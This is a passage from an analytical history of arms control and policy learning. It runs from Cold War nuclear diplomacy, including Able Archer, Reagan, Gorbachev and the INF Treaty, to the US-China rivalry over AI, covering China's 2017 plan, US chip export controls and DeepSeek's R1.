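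The timing gives Adler some support. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, found in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners took no interest in this approach. American scientists presented their argument at Pugwash in early 1964, and a flurry of Soviet articles in 1964 and 1965 discussed possible changes in military doctrine. But the change also followed the Cuban crisis and Khrushchev's removal from office in October 1964, which could have encouraged new thinking even without the American physicists' argument.

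Adler himself lists other reasons why the Soviet Union signed: its leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in technology, worried about missiles with several warheads, wanted formal equality with the United States, and hoped to save money. A realist could explain the treaty with those reasons alone. The experts' influence is easier to see in the form the agreement took, because fear of American technology explains why Soviet leaders wanted limits but not why they sought a limit on defence in particular.

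It is hard to prove that the Soviet Union changed its aims and not just its methods. In 1967 Kosygin rejected limits on missile defence alone. In 1972 his government accepted them together with limits on offensive missiles, which was close to what he had asked for. American technology had also improved by then, so the Soviet government faced a different choice.

Nye judges learning separately in five areas of nuclear relations. The events up to 1972 fit these areas as follows.

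| Area | What leaders on both sides had largely accepted by 1972 | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | A general nuclear war would be a catastrophe for both countries | Whether victory still had any meaning, as Talensky and Rybkin had argued |
| Control of weapons | An accident or misunderstanding could start a war | How much to reveal about their own safeguards |
| Proliferation | More nuclear states would be bad for both | How to treat their own allies' ambitions |
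| Arms race stability | Defending cities could lead to more warheads | Whether to limit the number of warheads on each missile |
| Structure of forces | Some weapons had to survive a first strike | Which weapons were threatening and which were safe |

The two governments agreed most easily where they faced a common danger and did not have to give up weapons they valued. Rivals could also learn from each other how to compete. Nye records a later case in which the US Air Force watched the Soviet military keep missiles on trains at their bases and decided that it could safely do the same.

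### When rivals can share safety technology

A government can have an interest in its rival's weapons being safe. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, installed on American nuclear weapons in Europe. A soldier or thief could not detonate a weapon without the code. The same locks on Soviet weapons would make Americans safer too. That December a Defense Department official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them.

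In a 2024 study summarised by Hatz, Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States has shared such technology in some cases and not in others. He compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and emphasises the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. An engineer can pass on a simple idea, such as putting a coded lock on a bomb, without revealing much. A more advanced lock is part of the weapon's design, so experts from both countries have to work together closely, and each country risks exposing secrets. The country receiving help also has a reason to hesitate, because a rival that supplies a lock may know how to jam it.

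This can prevent cooperation, as it did with China. In the early 1990s Chinese officials asked for help with such locks, and the Clinton administration refused because it thought the information would reveal too much about American weapons. The two countries could still cooperate on less sensitive matters. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that after the political opening of the early 1970s they worked together on nuclear science, nuclear power and the safety and security of civilian nuclear work. In 2016 they opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official contact, but experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

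RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the case of the locks to recommend early contact between experts, since later cooperation may depend on it. It suggests that discussing risk management or incident reporting may be safer than sharing technical methods. This fits Ding's finding, though discussing either topic would not by itself make a dangerous system safe.

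### Competition under mutual vulnerability

Some scholars went much further than the negotiators of 1972, arguing that nuclear weapons had transformed world politics. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, sets out their theory of the nuclear revolution. According to this theory, if neither side can win a nuclear war, a larger arsenal does not bring victory, allies and territory matter less, and a government defending what it already has will usually be more determined than its challenger. Wars, arms races and crises should therefore become rare.

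Lieber and Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), reply that nuclear powers have kept competing much as great powers did before. They argue that this was rational, because mutual vulnerability is hard to achieve and may not last. Better sensors and more accurate missiles can make a rival's weapons easier to find and destroy. Even if a small arsenal prevents an attack in peacetime, it may invite one during a war, when the enemy has a strong reason to destroy it. On this view, American planners had good reason to keep looking for a way out of mutual vulnerability after the United States signed the ABM Treaty.

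In their review of Lieber and Press's book *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, Craig and Amadae (2021) object that Lieber and Press fail to distinguish military planners from political leaders. American officers planned to win a nuclear war, but political leaders made major concessions to avoid one during the Berlin and Cuban crises, even though the United States had massive nuclear superiority. After Cuba, leaders on both sides avoided direct showdowns for the rest of the Cold War. Craig and Amadae also argue that a policy is not necessarily rational because a government has followed it for decades. For example, the United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years, which most historians now consider a mistake.

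Their first objection is persuasive, because a president's conduct in a crisis is better evidence of what he will risk than a military plan is. Their second shows only that the competition could have been irrational. Avey points out that the critics accept that major war between nuclear powers has become less likely, and that the pressures to compete vary among nuclear states. The remaining disagreement is about how much else changed, and the build-up of warheads after 1972 supports Lieber and Press on that point.

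Maurer's criticism concerns the agreements themselves. He distinguishes three purposes of arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. In May 1969 Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wrote that a deal could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Maurer's later book, *Competitive Arms Control*, argues that Nixon, Kissinger and Laird used the talks to steer competition towards areas where the United States was strong.

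The record supports Maurer on the motives of Laird and Packard. They wanted the United States to have four bases to the Soviet Union's one, but Nixon overruled them on numbers. They had more success on the details. Smith's side had wanted a complete ban, which would have been easier to verify, but Laird's side kept the right to test, do research and withdraw. Laird's side could therefore treat the treaty as a pause until Congress was willing to pay for more, while Smith and Rogers could regard it as permanent. This helps explain how Nixon got both groups to accept the treaty. It also means that his signature is not evidence that everyone in Washington had come to value mutual vulnerability.

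Maurer has since drawn policy advice from this history. His first rule, as summarised by NPEC, an American research group, is that the United States should not limit technologies in which it has a decisive advantage. Laird thought missile defence gave the United States such an advantage, and he accepted limits on it only because Congress would not fund it. He also hoped that operating even one site would give American engineers useful experience. The site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down.

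## Reagan, Gorbachev and the end of the nuclear build-up, 1983–1987

In 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union had close to 60,000 nuclear warheads between them, and both were putting new missiles into Europe. In December 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors watch. Soviet leaders had refused most of these terms four years earlier. This is the Cold War episode with the best evidence that a government changed its goals as well as its methods, although the evidence is much stronger for the Soviet Union than for the United States.

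The dispute over missiles in Europe began in 1976, when the Soviet Union started deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. In November 1981 the new president, Ronald Reagan, proposed to cancel them if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Under this "zero option", Moscow would have given up missiles it already had in exchange for NATO not deploying new ones. Soviet negotiators rejected it, and in November 1983 they walked out of the talks as the first American missiles arrived.

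### The Able Archer exercise

Earlier that month, NATO headquarters staff had rehearsed how they would get permission to use nuclear weapons. The exercise, Able Archer 83, was an annual event, but according to State Department historians, tension had mounted since a Soviet aircraft shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

On 5 November Leonard Perroots, head of intelligence for US Air Forces in Europe, read that Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany had orders to arm some aircraft and keep them ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied to the whole force there, it covered at least 108 planes. Perroots advised his commander to keep watching but not change the American alert level. A month later he saw a report that a Soviet air army had made preparations "for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In a 1989 memorandum that the State Department later published,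 he wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known this in time.

His memorandum prompted an inquiry by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. In 1990 the board concluded that Soviet fear of an American first strike had probably been real, and that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a "hair trigger". It listed more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights and the movement of nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to combat units. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) calls the board's findings the strongest evidence so far that the danger was genuine.

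In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles disagrees, using archives from the Soviet Union's former allies. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. When the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, next met on 15 November, it discussed domestic business. Miles also points out that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the scenario turned to nuclear weapons, when frightened leaders would have wanted their forces most ready.

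Miles is more convincing about the Politburo. The East German reports were written at the time by people who had no reason to play down a threat, although the recollections he adds from Soviet officers came years later. It is less certain exactly when the alert ended, because the American board found that Soviet units suspended ordinary flights until 10 November. Commanders may well have armed their aircraft as a precaution while their political leaders paid little attention.

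The board's criticism of American analysts is better supported than its account of Soviet fear. In May 1984 the analysts dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda, but admitted in the same document that they knew little about how Soviet leaders had interpreted the exercise. The board thought the analysts had assumed Soviet leaders knew the United States would never start a war. Acheson had reasoned similarly about NATO in 1949.

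The Able Archer episode is still politically sensitive. In November 2025 the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, published copies of records about it after the *Washington Post* reported that the State Department had quietly deleted them from its official history.

### What Reagan's diary shows

On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and he spent much of his second term negotiating with its leaders. In *The Reagan Reversal*, the political scientist Beth Fischer attributes much of this change to the 1983 war scare. Her explanation can be checked against Reagan's diary, which he wrote privately at the time.

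On 10 October 1983 Reagan watched an advance tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear weapons destroy the city of Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan (1983) wrote in that day's *Diary Entry* that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, which was already his policy. By 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he was calling the film "'anti-nuke' propaganda" and planning for his secretary of state, George Shultz, to argue on air afterwards that it supported the administration's course. There is little sign that the film changed what Reagan did.

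In the same entry Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to attack. He and Shultz had discussed setting up a small group of experts to open channels to Moscow. That day he also attended a "most sobering" briefing on American plans for nuclear war.

The entry does not mention Able Archer. Reagan wrote it two weeks before the report of Soviet nuclear preparations arrived, and none of his daily intelligence briefings had mentioned the exercise while it was under way. He had probably learned of Soviet fear through other channels.

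*The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) reports that in 2009 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia that ended on 14 November. In 1988, however, McFarlane had told an American official that reports of Soviet fear had not caused the change in policy. He said that Reagan had always meant to build up strength in his first term and negotiate in his second, and that Reagan thought the Soviets were either pretending or paranoid in ways he should ignore.

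The 1988 account is closer to the events and more specific, but the former adviser who gave it had reason to make Reagan's policy look planned. The account also fits poorly with Reagan's diary. On 14 June 1984 Reagan wrote that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and that he wanted to meet the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, to explore this face to face. He wrote this five days before the CIA director sent him a summary of Soviet military activity that he found "really scary".

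Reagan's view of the Soviet Union seems to have shifted between late 1983 and mid-1984, and the shift made him keener to talk. His aims predated this shift. He had proposed the zero option in 1981, and when he described the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" in a March 1983 speech, he also called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons.

Reagan's missile defence plan also came before the film and the exercise. On 23 March 1983 he asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative studied interceptors and lasers, some of them to be based in orbit. Reagan wanted a way out of the mutual vulnerability that the two countries had accepted in the 1972 treaty. This changed the stated aims of American policy more than the war scare did. Soviet leaders saw the initiative as an attempt to gain the ability to strike first,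 for the reasons American scientists had explained to them in the 1960s.

### New thinking

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. He and his advisers called their foreign policy "new thinking", and its central claim was that security could only be mutual. He told a television audience, "There can be no genuine security unless it is equal for all." He was acknowledging the security dilemma and accepting that his own country had contributed to it.

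In *The Gorbachev Revolution*, the political scientist Jack Snyder (1988) compared this with earlier Soviet doctrines by asking whether the West was hostile whatever the Soviet Union did, and whether attack or defence had the advantage in world politics.

| | Defence has the advantage | Offence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **The West is hostile whatever we do** | Molotov: arm heavily, stay isolated and make no concessions | Zhdanov: use foreign communist parties to attack the West from within |
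| **Western hostility depends on what we do** | Malenkov in the early 1950s, then Gorbachev: restraint will make the West less aggressive | Khrushchev and Brezhnev: relax tension while gaining ground |

The idea behind Gorbachev's policy had some precedent in Moscow. Georgi Malenkov, briefly the Soviet Union's leading politician after Stalin's death, had argued that a small atomic force was enough to deter the West and that military budgets could safely fall. He lost power in 1955, and no Soviet leader before Gorbachev had been able to base policy on the idea.

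The ideas behind Soviet "new thinking" survived and developed in research institutes. *Political learning by doing* (Stein, 1994) traces the phrase to two foreign policy specialists, Vladimir Lomeiko and Anatoly Gromyko, the son of the foreign minister who had opposed the Baruch Plan. Georgy Arbatov, who ran the Institute of the USA and Canada, sat on an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Its 1982 report, *Common Security*, argued that adversaries in the nuclear age could be safe only together. In 1987 three Soviet researchers concluded from this that the Soviet Union should keep enough forces to defend itself but too few to mount an offensive, a principle known as "reasonable sufficiency".

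American and Soviet natural scientists had their own contacts. In late 1983 five American researchers, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations of what became known as nuclear winter. They reasoned that burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for months. In their main scenario, temperatures in the middle of continents fell to between −15 and −25°C, and crops failed. Soviet modellers at the Academy of Sciences reached similar results, and the two groups discussed them over a satellite link.

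If the nuclear winter calculations were right, a country that launched a large attack might ruin its own harvests even if its enemy never fired back. The first model was crude, with no oceans or seasons, and by 1986 other American scientists had calculated a much milder cooling. Some of the more severe estimates returned in later models. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the work had been a great stimulus to him, but he was speaking long afterwards, and in the 1980s nuclear winter was also a convenient argument for a Soviet government campaigning against American missiles.

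A more practical exchange began in May 1986, when the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an American environmental group agreed to monitor nuclear tests together. By July, American seismologists were setting up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In 1963 the two governments had failed to agree on even a handful of inspections a year.

### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The government did not tell other countries. On 28 April, workers at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away found unexplained radiation, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a short statement. Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May, when he compared it with the far greater disaster of nuclear war and proposed an international system for reporting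 accidents.

Negotiators at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in the summer of 1986. It opened for signature on 26 September and came into force a month later. The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. It covers reactors of every kind, including military ones, as well as fuel plants, nuclear waste and radioactive materials in transport.

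The government concerned must notify the IAEA and any country that may be affected, directly or through the agency. It must do so "forthwith", though the convention sets no deadline in hours. The first message gives the time, place and nature of the accident. The government must then promptly supply what it knows about the likely cause, the quantity and type of material released, the weather, its radiation measurements and its steps to protect people. It must also update this information and answer other countries' questions. Each member names a contact point in advance.

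The convention does not require governments to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but they may, and all five nuclear powers of the non-proliferation treaty said they would. It also has no penalties. Like the hotline, it required very little of governments, which is one reason they could finish it in five months.

Gorbachev's new thinking began before the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, so the accident cannot have produced it. He had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and in January 1986 he had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000, with on-site inspections. The accident did strengthen his case against officials who kept bad news from the leadership. In September 1986, at a European conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors check military exercises on its territory. No one can say how much longer this would have taken without the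 accident.

### Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range weapons and remove all medium-range missiles from Europe. He also dropped the Soviet demand, made in 1983, that any deal on Europe count British and French missiles. Those missiles still pointed at the Soviet Union, and Britain and France were improving them, so the concession is some of the best evidence that Soviet aims had changed. Earlier leaders had wanted forces to match all their enemies combined, but Gorbachev was willing to accept less.

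On the second day the two leaders went much further than their advisers had planned. Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev said they could do it. But Gorbachev wanted the United States to confine missile defence research to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan would not agree. Reagan saw missile defence as insurance against cheating after the missiles were eliminated, while Gorbachev feared it would let the United States attack safely if it had kept some of its own.

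Reagan offered to share the missile defence technology. Gorbachev answered that the United States would not even share equipment for dairies. His doubt was reasonable, because a working defence would have been among the most secret and complicated systems either country had ever built. The meeting ended without an agreement. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was alarmed at how close the two leaders had come to agreeing to give up nuclear weapons, because without them Western Europe would have faced larger Soviet armies.

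### The 1987 treaty

At first Gorbachev would accept cuts in medium-range missiles only if Reagan limited missile defence. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued at a conference in Moscow that this condition was a mistake because the Soviet Union could overwhelm such a defence cheaply. Gorbachev dropped the condition on 28 February. Other advisers had been urging the same step, so Sakharov was at most one influence among several.

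Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty.

| Range of missile | Destroyed by the United States | Destroyed by the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–5,500 km | 677 | 889 |
| 500–1,000 km | 169 | 957 |
| **Total** | **846** | **1,846** |

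The treaty applied only to ground-launched missiles, and each country could keep the warheads. It removed a few per cent of the two arsenals. Its inspection rules were a bigger break with the past. Each government listed its missiles and their locations, and inspectors checked the list and watched the missiles being destroyed. Until 2001, they could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first and fewer later. Once inspectors named a site, their hosts had nine hours to get them there. For 13 years, American inspectors could also keep watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah.

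Some Soviet concessions angered the army, which had the most to lose, but the government overrode it. In April 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give up the SS-23, a new missile that, according to Soviet officers, could fly only 400 kilometres and so fell outside the treaty.

### Why Soviet policy changed

Economic decline is the simplest explanation, and the one realists prefer. Brooks and Wohlforth's *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) argues that Western companies were spreading research and production across borders, while the Soviet Union was cut off from these networks and falling behind. In their view, new ideas appealed to Soviet leaders because the old policy had become too expensive. They also complain that scholars had written dozens of elaborate studies of ideas but only a few thin accounts of the economic pressures.

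Gorbachev's private remarks are good evidence for this view. A week before Reykjavik, he told colleagues that the Soviet Union was already at the limit of its capabilities and would lose a new round of the arms race.

But economic pressure explains why Gorbachev wanted to save money better than it explains what he did. The INF Treaty saved little, because the Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles. By CIA estimates, Soviet military spending kept growing until 1988, three years after he took power. Stein notes that in 1983 the CIA expected economic problems to do little to restrain the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. People who knew about the decline at the time did not think it made retreat inevitable. Brooks and Wohlforth could answer that Gorbachev had to calm relations with the West before he could safely cut spending, which fits the order of events.

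Matthew Evangelista and Robert English put more weight on ideas. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista follows the Soviet scientists who met Western colleagues at Pugwash and elsewhere. He argues that outsiders struggled to be heard in so centralised a state, but that policy could change very quickly once they had persuaded its leader. English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* traces new thinking to intellectuals of the 1950s and 1960s, long before the economic crisis. The crisis therefore did not create the ideas, although it may explain why a leader finally wanted them.

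In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English criticised Brooks and Wohlforth for leaving out the new thinkers' influence. In their reply, *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, Brooks and Wohlforth considered whether Soviet hard-liners had an alternative, which is probably the best available test of that influence. Gorbachev's ideas mattered little if his rivals saw the same economic figures and wanted much the same retreat, but a great deal if they would have held on or retreated on harder terms.

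Most Soviet political leaders accepted that the army and the country's foreign commitments cost too much, but historians dispute whether senior officers agreed. Snyder described Yegor Ligachev, the second most powerful man in the Politburo, as a supporter of reform whose view of relations with the West still resembled Brezhnev's. A government under Ligachev would probably have looked for savings too, but it is much harder to imagine it giving up the SS-23 or ignoring British and French missiles.

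Snyder's own explanation is domestic politics. Stalin had built a party machine and a military industry that needed a foreign enemy to justify their power. Gorbachev wanted a modern economy, so he turned to educated professionals, who gained from calmer relations with the West. If this is right, concessions should have followed his victories over the old institutions. In May 1987 a young West German landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace his defence minister. But he had already made his main concessions on missiles. Snyder's account explains who supported the policy better than it explains when the policy changed.

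Stein argues that Gorbachev had few fixed views on security, listened to experts, and badly wanted to learn because his reforms at home depended on it. He tried things, saw them fail and adjusted. His retreat on missile defence between October 1986 and February 1987 fits this description well.

Gorbachev's beliefs before he started learning are harder to establish. One study of his speeches classed him as a traditionalist until March 1985 and a reformer afterwards. Stein replies that the earlier speeches are worthless as evidence because no rising Soviet politician could speak freely. Her own evidence includes a 1993 interview with Gorbachev, who by then had good reason to present himself as open-minded.

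Economic trouble probably made Soviet leaders look for a way out, and the ideas available to Gorbachev probably determined which way he took. This fits Legro's two-stage theory, because the SS-20s had prompted the deployment of American missiles in Europe and the institutes had another policy ready. In 1988 Snyder was still unsure whether Soviet civilians cared as much about carrying out a defensive doctrine as about announcing one. That December Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut 500,000 troops without waiting for the West. He also promised to withdraw from Eastern Europe the river-crossing units that an army needs mainly for advancing. This was close to complex learning, and it met Jervis's condition that a rival can tell defensive forces from offensive ones.

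### How the treaty ended

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Russia inherited the INF Treaty. In 2007 President Vladimir Putin complained that the treaty no longer served Russia's interests, because other countries near its borders were acquiring missiles that it could not have. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and in turn accused the United States over its missile defence launchers in Eastern Europe. American officials also disliked that the treaty bound the United States but not China, which had built a large force of the missiles it banned. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. In August 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe its own pause in deploying such missiles.

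Gorbachev's change of mind was not necessarily superficial, since the INF Treaty outlived his government by more than 27 years. But only a small group around him had believed in mutual security, and few of them kept any influence over Russian policy. In 1988 Snyder warned that parts of the new thinking were fragile and might not survive a hostile environment. Russian leaders say that NATO's expansion and the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 created such an environment, while American officials blame Russia's return to older ambitions. Realists can also point to China's missiles, which gave both countries a reason to leave the INF Treaty that they had not had in 1987.

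The inspections had stopped in 2001, so by 2014 neither country could send inspectors to settle the dispute over the cruise missile. The accident notification convention is still in force, and both countries belong to it.

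## The United States and China define AI as a contest, 2016–2025

China's government published a national plan for artificial intelligence in July 2017, and American companies and officials soon cited it as a reason for the United States to do more. In 2025 the White House declared that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. By then both governments treated AI as a national interest, but they defined that interest differently.

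### AlphaGo and the plans that came before it

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. Most Chinese had been confident that no machine could do this. In an account published by the Asia Society, the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote that more than 280 million people in China watched and that the country fell into an AI "fever" overnight. In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Less than two months later, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.

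Two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI said that AlphaGo's games had galvanised Chinese politicians, according to CNAS (2017), an American think tank. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) adds that the professors called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment". Lee goes further in his book, according to the Belfer Center's summary, and claims that President Xi Jinping reacted personally to AlphaGo's victory and declared that China had to lead in this technology. Lee invests in Chinese AI companies, and his book is thin evidence for what Xi thought.

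The dates suggest that AlphaGo's victories had only a limited influence on China's AI policy. Chinese ministries published a three-year AI plan in May 2016, two months after Lee Sedol's defeat (translated by CSET as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*). But they wrote it to carry out a policy from 2015, so AI was already on their agenda. In July 2016 the government chose 15 scientific "megaprojects" for generous funding, and it did not add AI to the list until February 2017, eleven months after Lee's defeat. Leaders who regarded that defeat as an emergency would probably have acted sooner. Ke Jie's defeat came too late to explain much, because AI had already appeared in the premier's annual work report for the first time (Fortune, 2017).

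The new megaproject was called "AI 2.0". The computer scientist Yunhe Pan made the case for it in December 2016 in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016). He cited AlphaGo as one example, but put more weight on the spread of sensors and data, and on demand from cities, hospitals and factories. He thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years.

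American planning may have influenced China's change of policy on AI as much as AlphaGo did. The Obama administration issued three reports on AI, including a research strategy in October 2016, according to Kania (2017). That strategy appeared after China's government had left AI off its megaproject list and before it reversed that decision. China's 2017 plan stated that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security, and Ding found signs that Chinese officials used American policy in particular as a reference point.

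Chinese organisations also had their own reasons to want an AI policy. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) reports that technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence, and the plan gave it a new office and a central role. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, who helped translate the plan, saw it as partly an effort to keep the science bureaucracy relevant (*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, 2017). AlphaGo probably sped up a policy that these groups already wanted and made it easier to explain to politicians, much as Sputnik helped American supporters of federal aid to schools.

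### What China's government wanted from AI

The State Council set targets for three dates, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists in detail.

| Date | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
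| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) | 10 trillion yuan |

Ding estimated that meeting the 2020 target alone would require the core industry to grow about tenfold in three years. The drafters were frank about China's weaknesses, including a shortage of top researchers and shortcomings in high-end chips and basic theory. Ding's rough index of AI capabilities, based on hardware, data, research and companies, gave China 17 out of 100 and the United States 33.

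Most of the plan concerned the use of AI in industry and public services. Rogier Creemers called it "not a moonshot", because it had dozens of objectives rather than the single clear one of the Apollo programme. Chinese officials hoped AI would restrain healthcare costs in an ageing country, improve transport in crowded cities and make civil servants more accountable. They also wanted it for social control, expecting it to help the authorities detect changes in the public mood early and to play an "irreplaceable" role in maintaining social stability. Police were already using facial recognition to track criminals and dissidents. Elsa Kania, another of the translators, pointed to the plan's provisions for sharing advances between civilian companies and the armed forces.

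China's May 2016 AI plan aimed for parity with other countries by 2018. Its July 2017 plan aimed for parity by 2020 and world leadership by 2030, though the higher ambition may partly reflect the much longer period it covered. The reasons officials gave changed more clearly. In 2016 they wrote almost entirely about economic growth, while in 2017 they put international competition and national security ahead of it.

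### The security commission and the chip controls

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. That year Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its members included many industry insiders.

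The commission reported in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter limits on exporting the machines that make advanced chips. Several commissioners' companies stood to gain from the spending, but the export limits threatened the sales of American chip firms.

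On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department required exporters to obtain a licence before selling China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. The rules also covered chips that foreign factories produced with American technology. Officials chose chips because China would find them harder to replace than any other part of AI. A company could copy a published method in weeks, but only a few firms, most of them in the United States or allied countries, could make the chips or the machines used to produce them.

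The export controls on advanced chips that the United States announced in October 2022 applied to all of China, whereas earlier controls had mostly targeted military users and particular companies, such as Huawei. Three weeks before the announcement, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This was a change of aim, because the government was now willing to give up sales to ordinary Chinese customers to hold back a whole industry, which it would previously have refused to do.

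No technological shock came just before the decision. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI to wide public attention, nearly two months later. The best explanation combines concern about China's growing power with the influence of an epistemic community. A *WIRED* report, relayed by Transformer, traced the controls to a few officials with links to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also served on the security commission. These officials had identified chips as a point of leverage before they entered the White House, and the policy closely matched their argument.

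After ChatGPT, some officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might be only a few years away. Many of them also feared that whoever built it first would gain a permanent advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". In this view, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, so a small lead widens by itself. The leading country then uses its AI to design new weapons and defences, and eventually it can disable a rival's forces, perhaps even its nuclear deterrent, with little loss to itself.

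A government with this belief is in the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds, because attack has the advantage and a rival's data centre looks the same whether it is used to design drugs or weapons. The argument holds only if the leading state can keep control of its own AI and its rival cannot copy it.

### DeepSeek and the reversal of methods

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned nearly as well as OpenAI's best public system. Anyone could download it. Within a week American technology shares fell sharply, and many politicians and business commentators called the release a "Sputnik moment". American Affairs judges that they overstated R1's technical advances.

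DeepSeek's release of R1 resembled the launch of Sputnik more closely than most of those who compared them realised. The Soviet missile test in August 1957 attracted much less notice than the satellite in October. Similarly, DeepSeek had released V3, the model on which it built R1, in December 2024, and had explained that it trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American rules. Specialists noticed, but most politicians did not until R1 reached the public. They then learned that a Chinese company was closer to the leading American ones than they had assumed, and had got there with inferior chips.

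Advocates quickly cited the release of DeepSeek's R1 model as support for what they already wanted. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on the day of the release, so R1 cannot have caused the decision. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, nevertheless said that DeepSeek proved Trump right to revoke it. The day after the release, Alexandr Wang, head of the military contractor Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", an argument Wang had been making for years.

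They drew opposite lessons about chips. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wanted tighter export controls so that American models would stay ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls "misguided", and Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. They disagreed about how the United States should win the contest, but none of them questioned whether it was in one, which in Nye's terms is simple learning.

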